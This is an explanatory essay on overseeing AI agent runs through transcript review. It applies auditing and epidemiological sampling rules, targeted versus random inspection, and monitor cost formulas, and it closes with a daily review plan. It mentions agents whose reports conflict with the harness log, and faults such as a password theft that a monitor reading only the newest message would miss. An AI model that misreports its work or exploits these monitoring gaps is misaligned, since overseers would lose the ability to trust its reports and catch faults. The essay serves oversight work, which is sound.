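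She also has to choose the fault rate that would worry her. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, uses the term "tolerable rate" for the highest acceptable rate of failures in a company's controls. It suggests 5% or less for an auditor who relies heavily on the sample, and 10% or more for one who has other evidence. A developer who notices half of all faults and wants to rule out a rate of 5% needs about 120 clean readings.

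The formula assumes that one run reveals nothing about the next, but runs from the same repository often share problems. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* handles the same difficulty with cows from one herd by multiplying the sample size by a "design effect",

D = 1 + (b − 1)ρ,

where *b* is the number sampled from each group and ρ measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 to 1. The coding sessions that Tang and colleagues studied give a rough idea of ρ. A session was 18 percentage points more likely to contain a visible problem if the previous session in the repository had one, which implies a correlation of about 0.18. If the developer reads 20 transcripts from each of 30 repositories, *D* is then 4.4, and her 600 readings are worth only about 136 independent ones. One transcript from each of 600 repositories would avoid the loss. The 0.18 comes from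 neighboring sessions and covers every kind of complaint, so it may not fit hidden faults.

### What a clean sample establishes

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addresses surgeons who reported no complications from new operations. If none of *n* operations causes a given complication, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30. This "rule of three" is the inverse of the sampling formula. If the developer reads 60 transcripts and notices no faults, the upper limit on the rate of faults she would notice is 5%. If she notices only half of all faults, the upper limit on the total rate is 10%.

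The rule means that if the rate were at the limit, only about 5% of samples of that size would be clean. It does not give a 95% chance that the rate is below the limit. Vets also have to settle for a limit of this kind because, as Meletis and colleagues explain, nobody can prove that a country is free of an infection without testing every animal with a perfect test.

Finding one fault does not establish that the rate is above the limit. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes this point about testing for disease. If the developer reads 600 transcripts to look for a fault with a limit of 1%, she would have a 26% chance of finding at least one case even if the true rate were only 0.1%.

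A clean sample is no evidence about faults that the reader cannot see. The PCAOB calls this nonsampling risk and notes that it remains even if an auditor examines every item. For example, an auditor who confirms the debts in a company's books won't discover debts that the company never recorded. To find them, the auditor has to start from a source that includes the missing items, such as shipping documents for unrecorded sales. The ticket developer should likewise start from the repository's full list of files, not from the files that the payments subagent mentions.

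The limit also applies only to runs like those in the sample. After the developer switches to a new model or gives the system a different kind of work, earlier readings that found no problems may provide very little evidence about the new runs.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate in the cost rule can backfire. Suppose the developer has read 100 clean transcripts, and a hidden fault would cost $2,000. The upper limit on *p* × *d* is 3%, so each further reading appears to be worth $60, and she decides to read all of the next 1,000 for $30,000. But she also found only one fault in 100 readings of a very similar system. Pooling the two samples gives 1 in 200, or 0.5%, so reading all 1,000 would avoid only about $10,000 in losses. The paper recommends using existing knowledge and the whole range of plausible rates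 instead of the worst one.

### Random and targeted checks

Auditors can test everything, choose specific items or take a sample. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, allows auditors to pick items that look suspicious or have a history of error, but forbids them to project the results onto the rest. Similarly, if a developer reads ten transcripts with failed commands and finds faults in six, she has learned that transcripts like these are a good place to look for faults, but she can't conclude that 60% of all her runs are faulty.

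A large trial in Gujarat showed how much a regulator can lose by ignoring what it already suspects. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator, which inspected factories itself and also collected the private audits described earlier. The sample was 960 heavily polluting plants, according to a summary, also titled *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials. The researchers assigned 481 of the plants to extra inspections. Each was due one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. The regulator could not choose which plants received the extra visits.

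The number of inspections more than doubled, but compliance rose only slightly. The random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator chose. Duflo and colleagues modeled how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. Half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest could get ten. In simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

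The threefold difference depends on the model, since no group of plants received extra inspections that the regulator had chosen. It also includes the response of factory owners who feared penalties, and an overseer can't expect that response from an agent whose run has finished. The finding about extreme polluters carries over better to AI supervision because it concerns detection. But the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

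Random checks can supply that information. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a conference paper on US workplace safety, used randomly assigned government inspections to estimate which workplaces benefited most. It estimated that by going where the predicted benefit was largest, inspectors could prevent 66% more injuries at the places they visited, at no extra cost. Without the random inspections, the researchers would have had much weaker evidence about workplaces that inspectors tended to ignore.

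An overseer can combine the two kinds of check and still estimate the overall rate if she weights the results. Suppose a program flags 100 of 1,000 runs. She reads 30 flagged runs, chosen at random, and finds 12 faults, then reads 30 of the others and finds one. She has found 13 faults in 60 readings, or 22%, but flagged runs made up half of her readings and only a tenth of the total. The weighted rate is

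0.1 × 12/30 + 0.9 × 1/30 = 7%.

This works only because she read some unflagged runs. If she had used all 60 readings on flagged runs, she would probably have found about 24 faults, but she would have had no estimate for the other 900 runs.

### What it costs to monitor every step

A model can read far more transcripts than a person, but the bill depends on how often it rereads them. Pramod and colleagues give the cost of monitoring one run as

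Cost = κ_in × Σ ℓ(Vₜ) + κ_out × Nₛ × Σ ℓ(oₜ).

Both sums run over the points *t* at which the monitor makes a judgment. ℓ(Vₜ) is the number of tokens it reads at that point, and ℓ(oₜ) is the number it writes. κ_in and κ_out are the prices per token, and *Nₛ* is the number of answers the monitor averages for each score.

If a run has *N* messages of *m* tokens each, reading each message once takes *mN* tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole run after every message takes in *m* tokens the first time, 2*m* the second and so on, for a total of

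m(1 + 2 + … + N) = mN(N + 1)/2.

This total grows quadratically because of the N² term. With 100 messages of 500 tokens each, reading the record once takes 50,000 tokens, while rereading it after every message takes about 2.5 million. Doubling the run to 200 messages doubles the tokens for a single reading but roughly quadruples those for rereading, to 10 million. At $2 per million tokens, the input for 1,000 of the 100-message runs would cost $100 with single readings and about $5,050 with rereading after every message.

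Checking the whole run only after every tenth message cuts the tokens read from 2.5 million to 275,000. The monitor could also read only the newest message each time, but it would then miss faults that are visible only across several messages, such as the password theft. Pramod and colleagues found that the gap between the two methods is smaller in practice than in the worst case, partly because most monitors don't judge after every message.

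False alarms also take up human time. A monitor that flags 10% of sound runs produces about 100 false alarms in 1,000 runs, which would take 33 hours to read at 20 minutes each. Earlier work that Pramod and colleagues cite allowed human review of only 2% of runs. The time available for reading should therefore determine how suspicious a run has to look before the monitor flags it.

### A plan for 1,000 runs a day

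Suppose a company's layered systems complete 1,000 runs a day, and its overseers have ten hours a day to read transcripts. At 20 minutes each, they can read 30, or 3% of the total.

A program first compares every report with the log. The PCAOB lists effective automation among the reasons to test every item instead of a sample. Fixed rules can easily extract from the log which files were opened and which commands failed. Matching these facts to a report in ordinary prose is harder, but a model can do it without the transcript, as in the test by Smyth and colleagues. This keeps the input short, so a company could afford to check every run. The comparison has to use the harness's log, not the agent's answers about its work. The PCAOB similarly doesn't accept answers from a company's staff alone as sufficient evidence.

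Suppose the program finds 50 reports that conflict with the log. The software returns each to its orchestrator with a list of the gaps, and 8 still conflict after the second attempt. Another 10 runs stop before an irreversible action and wait for approval. The overseers read all 18 in full, then spend the remaining four hours on 12 transcripts chosen at random from the other 982 runs.

The table assumes that a reader notices half of all faults and that each reading costs $30.

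| Transcripts | Number read | Chance of a hidden fault | Loss avoided if found | Value of one reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action pending | 10 | 2% | $20,000 | $200 |
| Report still conflicts with the log | 8 | 40% | $500 | $100 |
| Random choice from the rest | 12 | 1% | $500 | $2.50 |

The overseers need to read a random sample to measure what the triggers miss. The cost rule alone would exclude these readings, since each costs $30 and avoids $2.50 in losses. In 50 working days the overseers read 600 random transcripts, enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one instance of a fault that occurs in 1% of the remaining runs.

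If they find three faults in those 600, they can estimate the rate for the whole system. Auditors project what they find in a sample onto the items it was drawn from, then add what they find in the items they examine in full. Here the three faults project to about 245 among the 49,100 runs that no trigger selected. Because readers notice only half of all faults, the estimate doubles to about 490. If the full readings found 85 faults, the same correction gives 170. The total is about 660 faults in 50,000 runs, or 1.3%. Because the sample estimate rests on only three faults, the rate among the untriggered runs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

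The overseers should then use what they find to change the plan. At these rates, they find a fault in the random sample about once every 17 working days and spend roughly $6,000 on reading time to do so. If the fault is of a common kind that no rule covers, they can add a rule for it. The untriggered runs contain about ten faults a day, which together cause $5,000 in losses. A new rule that caught half of them in time would save $2,500 a day and repay the $6,000 in less than three days.
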